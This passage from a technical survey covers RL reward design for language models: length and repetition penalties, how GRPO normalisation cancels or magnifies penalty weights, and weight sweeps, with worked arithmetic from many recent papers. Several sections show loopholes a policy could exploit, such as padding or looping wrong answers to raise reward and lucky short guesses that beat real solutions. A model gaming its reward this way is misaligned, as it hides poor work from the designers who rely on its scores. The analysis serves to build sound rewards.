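A sharp threshold makes it easy to meet the lower bound, but small differences in length can then greatly reduce the reward. *DLER* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which any response over a length limit gets zero reward. The limit then has to be longer than the longest solution the designer wants to keep. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) allows five words more than a reference text, then multiplies the reward by an exponentially shrinking factor with a coefficient of 4. If the factor depends on the excess over the reference as a share of the reference's length, as the description suggests, an output five words over a 20-word reference keeps its full reward, but an output six words over keeps about 30 per cent.

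When a penalty rises gradually, the designer has to check the lower bound along the whole slope. *Lean Finder V2* (2026) trains a model to write difficult search queries for a library of formal mathematics. Its penalty on long queries starts at 40 tokens and reaches its maximum of 0.15 at 50. These lengths are based on real use, where 90 per cent of human queries had at most 37 tokens and 95 per cent at most 45. The penalty is meant to stop the model from adding needless text to make the search harder. But a harder search can earn up to 1 point, so padding that raises this reward by more than 0.15 still increases the total reward. The system also relies on other checks, including one that the query still matches its target.

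Multiplying the task reward by a penalty factor removes the upper bound if task rewards are never negative, because the product can't fall below zero. In the padded-answer example, any factor below 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, makes the padded answer score lower than a good answer with no deduction. *AffectGPT-RL* uses this form for its lists of emotion words. Aggarwal and Welleck use it in a second version of their reward, where a right answer earns 0.5 at the maximum requested length, more if it is shorter, and less if it is longer. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so a right answer that is slightly too long still scores higher than a wrong one.

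*CODA* (2026) describes a penalty that multiplies the base reward by a factor that shrinks as the output gets longer. When the base reward is negative, this penalty favors longer outputs. If a long output has a factor of 0.6, the reward for a right answer drops from 1 to 0.6, but the reward for a wrong answer rises from −1 to −0.6.

A multiplier can also reward guessing. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses the factor $1 + \alpha/L^\gamma$, where $L$ is the answer's length in tokens. The factor changes quickly for short answers but gives long solutions little incentive to get shorter. Suppose only right answers earn it, with $\alpha = 100$ and $\gamma = 1$. A 500-token solution that is right 90 per cent of the time earns 1.08 on average, while a 10-token guess that is right 10 per cent of the time earns 1.10. The designer should include a lucky guess among the outputs to score.

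Another way to protect the upper bound is to set a minimum total reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives partial credit for sound steps, subtracts 0.3 for looping without reaching the right answer and 0.5 for a missing final answer format, then raises any negative total to 0. No attempt can then score below an empty output, but further faults don't lower a score that is already 0.

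The last choice is whether to penalise every output or only correct ones. If only correct outputs are penalised, wrong answers keep their usual score, so a right answer still scores higher as long as the largest deduction is smaller than the gap between the usual scores for right and wrong answers. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a version in which a right answer earns 0.5 instead of 1 if it is longer than the median right answer for its prompt. However, a wrong answer can then repeat itself without penalty. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a reward of −1 for any output over the maximum length, because about 10 per cent of outputs in early experiments were abnormally long and repetitive.

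*ERR+* (2026) penalises long answers, whether right or wrong, but gives a bonus for brevity only to right ones. The bonus or deduction is always smaller than its weight, so a right answer scores higher than a wrong one whenever the weight is below the gap between their rewards before the length adjustment. If short wrong answers also got the bonus, the weight would have to stay below half that gap. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) applies the full penalty to overlong wrong answers, but for finished right answers it multiplies the penalty by the model's success rate on the problem. If a right answer earns 1 and the full penalty is 1, a right answer near the length limit keeps at least 0.75 on a problem the model solves a quarter of the time, but can drop almost to zero on a problem it always solves.

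### Checking Phi-4-reasoning's reward

Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives enough detail to test a complete reward. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with

$$R = \tfrac{8}{13}R_{\text{acc}} + \tfrac{1}{13}R_{\text{rep}}$$

The accuracy term $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a right answer of up to 25,600 tokens and falls to 0.5 at the 31,744-token limit. For a wrong answer, it rises from −1 at zero length to −0.5 at 3,702 tokens and stays there. The rise is meant to encourage longer thinking. An output without an end-of-sequence token gets −0.5.

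The repetition term $R_{\text{rep}}$ depends on five-word runs that occur more than five times. It is the negative of the larger of two measures, the share of all five-word runs that repeat this often and the count of the most frequent one divided by a fifth of the number of words. If a repeated phrase of five or more words fills the whole output, the term is about −1. An ordinary 3,000-word answer that uses one five-word phrase 12 times gets only about −0.02.

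| Output | Accuracy part | Repetition part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, under 25,600 tokens, no repetition | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Right, but almost entirely repetitive | 0.62 | −0.08 | 0.54 |
| Wrong, very short | −0.62 | 0 | −0.62 |
| Wrong, 3,702 tokens, no repetition | −0.31 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Wrong, 3,702 tokens, almost all a looped phrase | −0.31 | −0.08 | −0.38 |
| Endless loop of a phrase | −0.31 | −0.08 | −0.38 |

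The upper bound is no problem because a right answer always scores far above a wrong one, but the lower bound fails for short wrong answers. Stretching one to 3,702 tokens adds 4/13 to its score, and filling the space with a looped phrase subtracts only 1/13, so the repetition weight would have to be more than four times as large to deter this padding. An endless loop also scores higher than any finished wrong answer shorter than about 2,470 tokens.

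This loophole may have mattered little in practice, because the starting model had already learned from 1.4 million worked examples and may rarely have written such short wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 63.1 to 78.0 per cent, so the loophole did not ruin training. However, the share of outputs cut off at the length limit also rose. The reward does not discourage this when the answer would be wrong anyway, because a cut-off output scores the same as a finished wrong answer of more than 3,702 tokens.

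### Comparing published weights

A designer can compare weights across systems by dividing the penalty for a typical breach by the difference in task reward between success and failure. For *Phi-4-reasoning*, failure in the table means a wrong answer of at least 3,702 tokens.

| System | Breach | Cost | Success minus failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MAGE* | Invalid action | 0.5 | 20 | 2.5% |
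| *MAGE* | Output at maximum length | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* | Looped phrase throughout | 0.08 | 0.92 | 8% |
| *Lean Finder V2* | Query of 50 tokens | 0.15 | 1 | 15% |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | 1,000 tokens off target | 0.3 | 1 | 30% |
| *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* | Loop without the right answer | 0.3 | 1 | 30% |
| *Think Twice* | Right answer longer than the median | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |

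These shares are a rough guide to common practice, not a recommended range. A penalty has to outweigh the reward gained from the fault, so 5 per cent is enough if the fault adds nothing, but even 30 per cent is too weak if it adds 40 per cent.

The first weight also depends on the scale of the other reward terms. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), a system for detecting forged content, rewards correct format with 0.2 and subtracts up to 1 for repeated trigrams. A repetition penalty of 0.2, which ordinary technical prose can reach, cancels the whole format reward.

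*Thinking Fast and Right* (Su and Cardie, 2025) uses a much higher weight. Its length penalty starts at 0.001 per token, when answers average 5,000 tokens, so a correct answer of average length scores −4 in total. Even after training had shortened the average to between 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, that weight would have subtracted 1.5 to 2 points. The main run remained stable because the researchers lowered the weight whenever accuracy fell below a reference level, and it reached zero by about step 100. When they adjusted the weight ten times more slowly, it stayed high for too long and the model collapsed into very short, poor answers. This fits the bound, although the collapse took time, probably because the policy had few very short outputs to reinforce at first.

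### Testing a rule on stored outputs

A designer can also apply a proposed reward to outputs the starting model has already produced. *The Halt Vector* (2026) reports such a check on 3,000 problems with eight attempts each. Correct answers took about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. If those were the shortest possible solutions, the limits on the per-token penalty would be about 0.00043 and 0.00014.

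The researchers then tested a reward for staying within a length budget. When all problems shared one budget, about 52 per cent of them gave the algorithm no difference in reward to learn from. Setting each problem's budget at the 30th percentile of the lengths of its correct answers reduced this to about 1 per cent.

In actual training, however, a simple global length penalty did better than every per-problem budget tested. It reached 80.3 per cent accuracy on a set of competition problems and shortened the reasoning by 5.9 per cent. The stored outputs could be used to identify which rewards gave the algorithm something to learn from, but not to predict which one would train the best model.

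## How the training algorithm changes the weight you set

The bounds in the previous section compare total rewards, but GRPO normalises these totals within each group before it updates the policy. This normalisation determines the *effective weight*, the influence a penalty has on the update, and in some groups it removes the weight the designer set.

### When every answer in a group is right

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEAD*, a method for shortening a model's reasoning, derive the simplest case. Suppose every rollout in a group is right, so each earns 1 and loses $wP_i$, where $P_i$ is its length penalty. The mean total is $1 - w\bar P$, and the standard deviation of the totals is $w$ times that of the penalties. The advantage is therefore

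$$\hat A_i = \frac{(1 - wP_i) - (1 - w\bar P)}{w\,\mathrm{std}(P)} = -\frac{P_i - \bar P}{\mathrm{std}(P)}$$

The weight $w$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The table shows this for four right answers, where the penalty term is each answer's length in thousands of tokens.

| Length | Total at weight 0.1 | Total at weight 0.001 | Advantage at either weight |
|---|---|---|---|
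| 200 | 0.98 | 0.9998 | +1.34 |
| 400 | 0.96 | 0.9996 | +0.45 |
| 600 | 0.94 | 0.9994 | −0.45 |
| 800 | 0.92 | 0.9992 | −1.34 |

At a weight of zero, the four totals are equal and the group has no effect on training. At any positive weight, length has the same full effect. Training then makes the 800-token answer less probable although it is right. Its advantage of −1.34 is lower than the −1 that a wrong answer gets when half the group is right. The size of the length differences doesn't matter either, since right answers of 497, 499, 501 and 503 tokens would get the same four advantages.

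In practice, the formula has a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. The weight then has some effect on the advantage, but only when the totals are almost identical. With a constant of 0.0001, the 800-token answer would still have an advantage of −1.34 at a weight of 0.1, but about −0.93 at 0.001.

The penalty stays closer to the strength you set in a mixed group, where the gap between right and wrong answers accounts for most of the standard deviation. If half the answers are right, the standard deviation is about 0.5. At a weight of 0.1, an extra 300 tokens then lower a right answer's advantage by about 0.06. In the all-right group, being 300 tokens over the mean lowers it by 1.34, about 22 times as much. The same weight therefore penalizes length much more strongly on easy questions than on hard ones.

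All-right groups also become more common as the policy improves. With 16 rollouts, a question that the policy gets right 90 per cent of the time produces an all-right group 19 per cent of the time, rising to 85 per cent at 99 per cent accuracy. In one training run for *DLER*, nearly 40 per cent of prompts had 16 successful rollouts in the middle and later phases. The effect of a fixed length weight can therefore become harsher during training. If the penalty also covers wrong answers, the weight cancels in all-wrong groups too, and which wrong answers become more probable depends only on length.

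Something similar happens when the task reward and the penalty offset each other. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that the totals then bunch together, so the standard deviation shrinks and noise can produce large advantages. In the first section's example, the repetitive output A and the clean output B had equal totals at a weight of about 0.67. At 0.66, A is ahead by 0.002, and at 0.67 it is behind by 0.001. With only these two outputs in the group, GRPO changes A's advantage from +1 to −1, so a 0.01 change in the weight reverses a full-sized update.

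### A single answer among abstentions

Normalisation can also cancel the penalty for wrong answers. Under the abstention rule described earlier, where a wrong answer loses $\lambda$, the policy should answer when its chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Che and colleagues show that group normalisation can replace this threshold with 50 per cent.

Suppose one rollout in a group of $G$ gives an answer and earns $r$, while the others abstain. The mean is $r/G$ and the standard deviation is $|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the advantage of the answer is

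$$\hat A = \frac{r - r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \pm\sqrt{G-1}$$

With $G = 16$ rollouts, the advantage is +3.87 for a right answer and −3.87 for a wrong one, whatever the value of $\lambda$, so every $\lambda$ acts as if it were 1. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(2p-1)\sqrt{G-1}$, which is positive when $p$ is above one half.

With $\lambda = 4.5$, the threshold should be 82 per cent, but in these groups training encourages answers that are right 60 per cent of the time. With $\lambda = 1/3$, the threshold should be 25 per cent, but training discourages answers that are right 40 per cent of the time.

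The same arithmetic applies to any penalty that only one rollout incurs. If 15 rollouts have equal total rewards and the sixteenth differs only by repeating a phrase, its advantage is −3.87 at any positive penalty weight. This is the largest magnitude an advantage can have in a group of 16.

Che and colleagues' result holds when the policy answers so rarely that few groups contain two answers. When answers are somewhat more common, the designed threshold applies again. For a question with a 60 per cent chance of success and $\lambda = 4.5$, training therefore raises a very low answer rate but lowers a higher one. The rate settles at a level roughly proportional to $1/G$, where $G$ is the group size.

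Che and colleagues confirmed the formula by enumerating all possible group outcomes. They also tested it on Qwen2.5 1.5B by training only a four-parameter component that decided whether to answer. Once answers were rare enough, changing $\lambda$ made no difference to the updates. This is good evidence for the mathematics but not yet for full-scale training, because their full-model runs did not use group normalisation. Discarding groups with identical rewards, as *DAPO* does, would not restore the effect of $\lambda$. It removes the groups where every rollout abstains, but a lone answer in a remaining group still gets the same advantage whatever the value of $\lambda$.

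### Does a length term on wrong answers cause collapse?

Lee and colleagues blame group normalisation for a more visible failure. In June 2026, they reported using GRPO to train Qwen3 1.7B on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. Every right answer earned 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. In three runs, the reward for wrong answers also included a length term, with a weight $\beta$ of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Two other runs omitted this term and differed from each other only in random seed.

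The table gives percentage accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The starting model scored 88.8 per cent with 5,553 tokens.

| Step | No term, run 1 | No term, run 2 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6 (4,678) | 87.8 (2,778) | 87.8 (2,879) | 88.0 (3,366) | 86.8 (3,874) |
| 600 | 88.0 (3,937) | 80.6 (1,634) | 76.0 (1,598) | 83.8 (1,823) | 87.6 (2,912) |
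| 800 | 87.0 (2,977) | 67.8 (970) | 65.4 (1,005) | 62.8 (832) | 82.8 (1,812) |
| 1,000 | 87.8 (2,571) | 55.8 (984) | 62.4 (881) | 56.0 (594) | 67.8 (1,392) |
| 1,200 | 84.4 (2,255) | 59.6 (591) | 65.8 (901) | 61.8 (991) | 66.2 (1,453) |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a continuous length term on wrong answers leads to collapse even at a tiny weight. They consider a correct-only penalty necessary but not sufficient for stability. These five runs are weak evidence that the term on wrong answers causes collapse. All three runs with it collapsed, but so did one of the two without it. If the term made no difference and four of the five runs would have collapsed anyway, the survivor would be a correct-only run 40 per cent of the time. Even the survivor did badly on harder problems, dropping from 55.3 to 33.2 per cent on OlympiadBench.

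A wider comparison looks stronger. The researchers count eight collapses out of eight for methods with a continuous length term on wrong answers, and one out of six for the rest. However, the first group appears to include GRPO-LEAD, an older method unrelated to that of Wei and colleagues. According to the appendix, its reward for a wrong answer is −1 regardless of length. Moving it to the other group changes the counts to seven out of seven and two out of seven. The difference is still large, but the methods also differ in other ways.

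There is also a contradiction about what the term rewarded. The printed formula for a wrong answer of length $\ell$, with a token limit of $L$, is

$$-\beta\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.10$, a wrong answer that uses a tenth of the limit scores −0.09 and one that uses nine tenths scores −0.01, so longer wrong answers score higher. This version appears in both the main text and the appendix, but the derivation of the collapse uses a reward of $-\beta\ell$, which gives shorter wrong answers the higher score.

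If the printed formula is the one used in training, the term discouraged the shortening it is supposed to have caused. The brevity bonus for right answers would then be a more likely cause, since all five runs had it. The results fit this explanation slightly better. Among the four runs that collapsed, those with a larger $\beta$ had longer outputs at step 400, and the run with $\beta = 0.10$ collapsed last. But with only one run per weight, this pattern could be due to chance.

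Lee and colleagues also wrongly derive that the advantages of two incorrect answers grow without limit when the answers have almost the same length. With two rollouts, the standard deviation is always half the difference between their rewards, so the advantages are exactly +1 and −1. In the appendix, they get an infinite result by shrinking the standard deviation while keeping the length difference fixed, which is impossible.

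The weight still cancels out when every answer in a group is wrong, so a $\beta$ of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.10. But Lee and colleagues calculate that even for a problem the model solves only 20 per cent of the time, all 16 answers are wrong in just 2.8 per cent of groups. Groups with all answers right are probably much more common for a model that starts near 89 per cent on MATH-500, and in those groups the brevity bonus has its full effect whatever its weight.

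The evidence is clearer that length pressure in general can be harmful. A model trained with a reward that subtracted up to 0.3 for length from every answer, right or wrong, ended at 68.0 per cent accuracy and 561 tokens, while one trained using GRPO with a reward for correctness alone stayed at 88.8 per cent. Excluding wrong answers from a length penalty is a reasonable precaution, but the penalty still pushes right answers to be shorter. Lee and colleagues' method, ACOER, therefore also reduces the brevity bonus when accuracy falls.

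### Normalising each reward separately

One remedy is to normalise the task reward and the penalty separately before combining them:

$$\hat A_i = w_T\,\frac{T_i - \bar T}{\mathrm{std}(T)} - w_P\,\frac{P_i - \bar P}{\mathrm{std}(P)}$$

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula with both weights fixed at 1 to stop the reward with the largest spread from dominating. Suppose two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Under GRPO, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so training mostly ignores the reward with the smaller spread. Normalising each reward separately makes both correlations 0.71.

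One test of this used translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. GRPO raised Llama 3.2 3B's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model produced simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model, used as a judge, rated GRPO's translations better than the starting model's in 35.6 per cent of cases, compared with 68.8 per cent for MO-GRPO's.

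In MO-GRPO, multiplying a penalty by 10 before normalisation has no effect in any group, so a mild penalty for untidy formatting can have as much influence as the reward for a right answer. Equal influence is convenient when nobody knows the scale of the rewards, but a penalty designer usually wants the task reward to count more than the penalty.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by applying the weights after normalisation, then rescaling the combined advantages across the whole batch. Before this rescaling, the 800-token answer in the all-right group above would have an advantage of −0.134 at a weight of 0.1 and −0.00134 at 0.001. Since the rescaling divides every group by the same number, the length term stays small relative to the correctness term in other groups. But if almost every group in the batch is all-right, the weight largely cancels again.

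GDPO still has some of GRPO's problems. It makes a long right answer less probable, and it magnifies a difference of two tokens as much as a difference of 200. It also can't resolve a conflict between exactly opposite rewards. If three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on another, the normalised rewards cancel exactly when their weights are equal, although Liu and colleagues say GDPO would give these rollouts non-zero advantages. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) criticises GDPO more broadly for still adding the rewards together before updating the policy, so that conflicting rewards can interfere with each other.

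GDPO generally did better than GRPO in experiments by Liu and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B to use software tools, with rewards for correct calls and for format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and the format was correct 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. They also trained three models on mathematics with a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. The smallest model scored 29.4 per cent on AIME problems with GDPO and 23.1 per cent with GRPO. On easier benchmarks, the two larger models sometimes did slightly better with GRPO.

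Applying the length weight after normalisation did not make it a reliable control. With a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues think this is because staying short is much easier to learn than solving the problem. When they gave the length reward only to correct answers, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

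In *LEAD*, Wei and colleagues normalise each reward separately but argue that no fixed weight stays suitable throughout training. Their method moves weight towards the reward that still varies between rollouts and has room to improve. It also changes the length reward so that it peaks at the average length of the right answers to each problem. If this reward falls equally fast on both sides of the peak, right answers of 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens get length advantages of −1, +1, +1 and −1. The length reward now discourages the 200-token answer as much as the 800-token one, so this group no longer pushes the policy towards ever shorter answers.

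### Dropping the division by the standard deviation

A simpler change is to subtract only the group mean, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *Aryabhata 2* do. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced this as part of the Dr. GRPO variant, arguing that dividing by each group's standard deviation gives some questions more influence than others. Leaving out the division also preserves the weight, as the advantage of the 800-token right answer shows.

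| Method | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| MO-GRPO | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| GDPO, before batch rescaling | −0.134 | −0.00134 |
| Group mean only | −0.03 | −0.0003 |

Without the division, making the weight a hundred times smaller makes the advantage a hundred times smaller, −0.0003 instead of −0.03. The abstention rule also works as designed again. When $\lambda = 4.5$, a lone wrong answer among 15 abstentions gets an advantage of about −4.2 and a lone right one about +0.94, so the threshold returns to 82 per cent.

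Removing the division can leave a small reward with too little influence. In Liu and colleagues' tool-use experiment, 0 per cent of outputs had the correct format without the division, averaged over five runs. The reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3, while the format reward was only 0 or 1. Under GRPO, whenever all the calls in a group scored the same, the division probably magnified the format reward into a full-sized update. Without the division, the designer has to choose a format weight large enough to affect training.

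Dr. GRPO also removes the bias that comes from dividing each rollout's update by its length. With an advantage of +1, every token of a 1,000-token right answer gets a push of 1/1,000, and every token of a 4,000-token one gets 1/4,000. Longer wrong answers likewise get a weaker downward push per token. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains that this encourages short right answers and long wrong ones, even when the reward has no length term. Dropping the standard deviation leaves this bias in place, so the update also has to give every token equal weight, as *DAPO* does, or divide by a constant.

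*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same length division in many open-source versions of PPO, so a developer should check for it there too. But this division doesn't explain every difference between training runs. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers with training on wrong ones, and found the same performance trends when it repeated the comparison without the length bias.

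### Capping the weight in each group

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, keep GRPO's normalisation but calculate a new weight for every group. Their aim is that no right answer should ever have a negative advantage. The method estimates a target length for each problem and penalises only right answers that exceed it. If $E_i$ is the number of excess tokens, the longest right answer stays at or above the group mean when

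$$w \le \frac{\text{share of wrong answers}}{\max(E) - \mathrm{mean}(E)}$$

Suppose three answers are right, with lengths of 200, 400 and 600 tokens, and a fourth is wrong. If the target is 200 tokens, the excess lengths are 0, 200 and 400 for the right answers and 0 for the wrong one. The largest excess is 400 and the mean is 150, so the largest allowed weight is 0.25/(400 − 150), or 0.001. At that weight, the total rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Their mean is 0.6, so the 600-token answer has an advantage of zero.

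SmartThinker always uses the largest allowed weight. When every answer is right, the weight is zero because the share of wrong answers is zero. This avoids the cancellation completely, but removes the pressure to be brief on the problems where shortening is probably safest.

Hu and colleagues compared adjusting the weight for each group with using a fixed weight of 0.001 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 60.7 per cent before training, 61.9 per cent with the changing weight and 57.5 per cent with the fixed one. The fixed weight also shortened answers further, to 3,644 tokens instead of 5,169. It was a harsh penalty, because a right answer more than 1,000 tokens over its target scored below a wrong one. A smaller fixed weight might have closed much of the accuracy gap, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from adjusting the weight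 for each group.

### Is the optimiser or the penalty to blame?

*DLER* attributes the accuracy lost under length penalties mainly to the optimiser. It set a strict length limit of 4,000 tokens and replaced each group's standard deviation with one calculated over the whole batch. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling under ordinary GRPO. With the batch-wide standard deviation, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 percentage points higher at a similar length.

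This did not recover all the lost accuracy, so the researchers added two changes from *DAPO*. They let training raise the probability of rare tokens further in each update, because the usual limit often affected words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which start new lines of reasoning. They also replaced prompts whose rollouts had all succeeded or all failed. At the start of training, all 16 rollouts failed for nearly half the prompts, mostly because the answers were too long. Without this replacement, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens despite a limit of 4,000. The full recipe restored the original accuracy and shortened answers by more than 70 per cent.

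These results show that the optimiser matters, but the form of the penalty may matter too. Under *DLER*'s limit, a short answer earns a reward only if it is right, which already protects correctness. Liu and colleagues, mostly the same NVIDIA researchers, later used much of this recipe with a separate reward for any answer under 4,000 tokens. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME fell from 55.4 to 53.1 per cent. When they gave the length reward only to right answers and kept the same optimiser, accuracy rose to 57.7 per cent. Some of that gain may have come from longer reasoning, since the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

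## Tuning the weight by sweeps, feedback and constraints

Arithmetic narrows the range for a penalty weight, but the designer still has to find out how the policy responds in training. The direct way is a *sweep*, in which the designer trains the same model several times with different weights. Other methods adjust the weight during a single run or fit it to ranked examples before training starts.

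### Setting up a sweep

A reasonable sweep includes the calculated first weight and 0.25, 0.5, 2 and 4 times that weight. It also needs a run with a weight of zero, because otherwise the designer can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the rest of training.

The designer measures each run's task score and fault rate on prompts held back from training, then plots one against the other. A weight is a poor choice if another weight gives both a higher score and fewer faults. The choice among the remaining weights depends on how much task score the designer would give up to remove a fault.

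Each weight also needs several random seeds. The two runs by Lee and colleagues that differed only in random seed ended almost 25 points apart on MATH-500. With only one run per weight, a researcher could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the weight.

Repeating runs takes a lot of compute. Each of these runs took about 48 GPU-hours for a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, so testing five weights with three seeds each would take 720. Shorter runs use less compute, but they can only rule weights out. At step 400, the run that later collapsed was still less than a point behind the other. One compromise is to train once with every weight, then repeat only the best two or three at full length.

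### A sweep with a plateau

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, published a sweep of five weights for a method called GR3. It multiplies the task reward by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the output's length and $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group. At $\alpha = 0.33$, a right answer of average length keeps 75 per cent of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60 per cent. At $\alpha = 1$, they keep 50 and 33 per cent.

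The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems.

| Weight $\alpha$ | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 accuracy (%) | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 16,531 | 83.9 | 5,399 |
| 0 (ordinary GRPO) | 39.6 | 13,054 | 85.6 | 7,138 |
| 0.10 | 43.2 | 10,759 | 88.2 | 3,419 |
| 0.20 | 45.1 | 10,174 | 88.9 | 2,838 |
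| 0.33 | 45.2 | 8,381 | 89.3 | 2,214 |
| 0.50 | 40.5 | 7,923 | 87.1 | 1,705 |
| 1.00 | 34.9 | 6,316 | 83.0 | 848 |

Accuracy is nearly flat for weights from 0.10 to 0.33 and falls at higher weights. The best choice is therefore near the upper end of that range, where outputs are shortest without a clear loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues chose 0.33.

With a penalty weight of 1.00, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 4.9 points over the starting model, while ordinary GRPO, the zero-weight run, gained 9.6 points. The strong penalty therefore removed about half of the possible gain from training, which a comparison with the starting model alone would not show.

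A moderate penalty did better than none. Li and colleagues think this is because long outputs spread the reward over many unimportant tokens. Another possibility is that shorter outputs were less likely to reach the 16,384-token limit during training. The table reports one result per weight, so differences of a point or two on the plateau mean little.

### Choosing a weight with a short calibration run

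Li and colleagues also describe a way to find the upper end of the plateau with less computation. Early in training, they test candidate weights on the sampled groups and check whether a hypothetical answer with the group's average length and highest task reward would still have a non-negative advantage. They choose the largest weight that passes in at least 99.9 per cent of groups.

For example, suppose a group has three right answers of 400 tokens and one wrong answer of 2,800, so the average length is 1,000. At $\alpha = 1$, the right answers each get a reward of 0.71 and the group mean is 0.54. A right answer of average length would get only 0.50, so training would discourage it and the check fails. At $\alpha = 0.33$, the group mean is 0.66 and a right answer of average length would get 0.75, so the check passes. The largest weight that passes for this group is about 0.71.

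When every answer in a group is right, the check fails at any positive weight unless the answers are all the same length. Li and colleagues therefore discard these groups, which also avoids the problem described in the previous section, where the weight cancels out.

The chosen weight does not carry over to other tasks. For chat, Li and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.00133$, about 250 times smaller than for mathematics. This reduces the reward for a response of average length by only about 0.13 per cent. Yet on a chat benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with this weight averaged 1,178 tokens per response, compared with 2,343 after ordinary GRPO, and scored slightly higher. Group normalisation may explain why such a small weight was enough, since it magnifies small deductions when the scores in a group are similar.

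### How much credit should a long right answer keep?

*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tuned a penalty with a different form. Like HAPO, it records the length of the shortest correct answer so far to each training problem. A wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer earns 1 if it is at most 10 per cent longer than that record and a reduced credit if it is longer. Lowering this credit strengthens the penalty.

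They tried four values on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The last column is accuracy per thousand tokens, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Credit for a long right answer | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | MATH-500 tokens | Accuracy per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 12,019 | 81.0 | 4,636 | 7.2 |
| 0 | 7.9 | 1,510 | 43.6 | 314 | 61.4 |
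| 0.3 | 16.9 | 2,781 | 70.4 | 651 | 43.1 |
| 0.5 | 28.8 | 5,350 | 82.2 | 1,417 | 23.3 |
| 0.7 | 35.8 | 7,557 | 84.8 | 2,343 | 14.7 |

At a credit of 0, a long right answer earns no more than a wrong one. This probably affected most right answers, because the record can only get shorter. In a preliminary run, the shortest right answers on record averaged about 1,000 tokens after 55 steps, while current outputs averaged about 6,300. A lucky short guess can also set a record that no proper solution will match.

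Accuracy per thousand tokens is a risky measure for choosing a weight. It is highest for the model that gets fewer than 8 per cent of the AIME problems right, because that model's output length fell by a larger proportion than its accuracy. A plot of accuracy against length shows the collapse in accuracy.

Bian and colleagues chose 0.5 because they considered the longer outputs at 0.7 impractical. A designer who cares more about accuracy would choose 0.7, which did better on four of the five benchmarks. The sweep has no run with a credit of 1, so we can't tell whether even 0.7 lowered accuracy compared with training without the length rule.

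The effect of the credit also depends on the optimiser. ExpThink divides each advantage by the number of correct answers in the group. When Bian and colleagues kept the credit at 0.5 but divided by the standard deviation instead, as GRPO does, outputs were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long. Accuracy rose from 28.8 to 35.4 per cent on AIME 2024 but fell from 82.2 to 77.4 per cent on MATH-500. A designer who changes the normalisation should therefore repeat the sweep.

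### Separating easy and hard prompts

An average over all prompts can hide opposite effects. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) calculate a length advantage only among the correct answers to a problem. They multiply it by a global weight and by the share of answers that are correct, which makes the penalty weaker on hard problems. When they raised the global weight from 0.2 to 0.3, accuracy on MATH500 rose to 86.5 per cent. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, accuracy fell with every increase in the weight, from 24.9 per cent at 0.2 to 23.1 per cent at 0.5.

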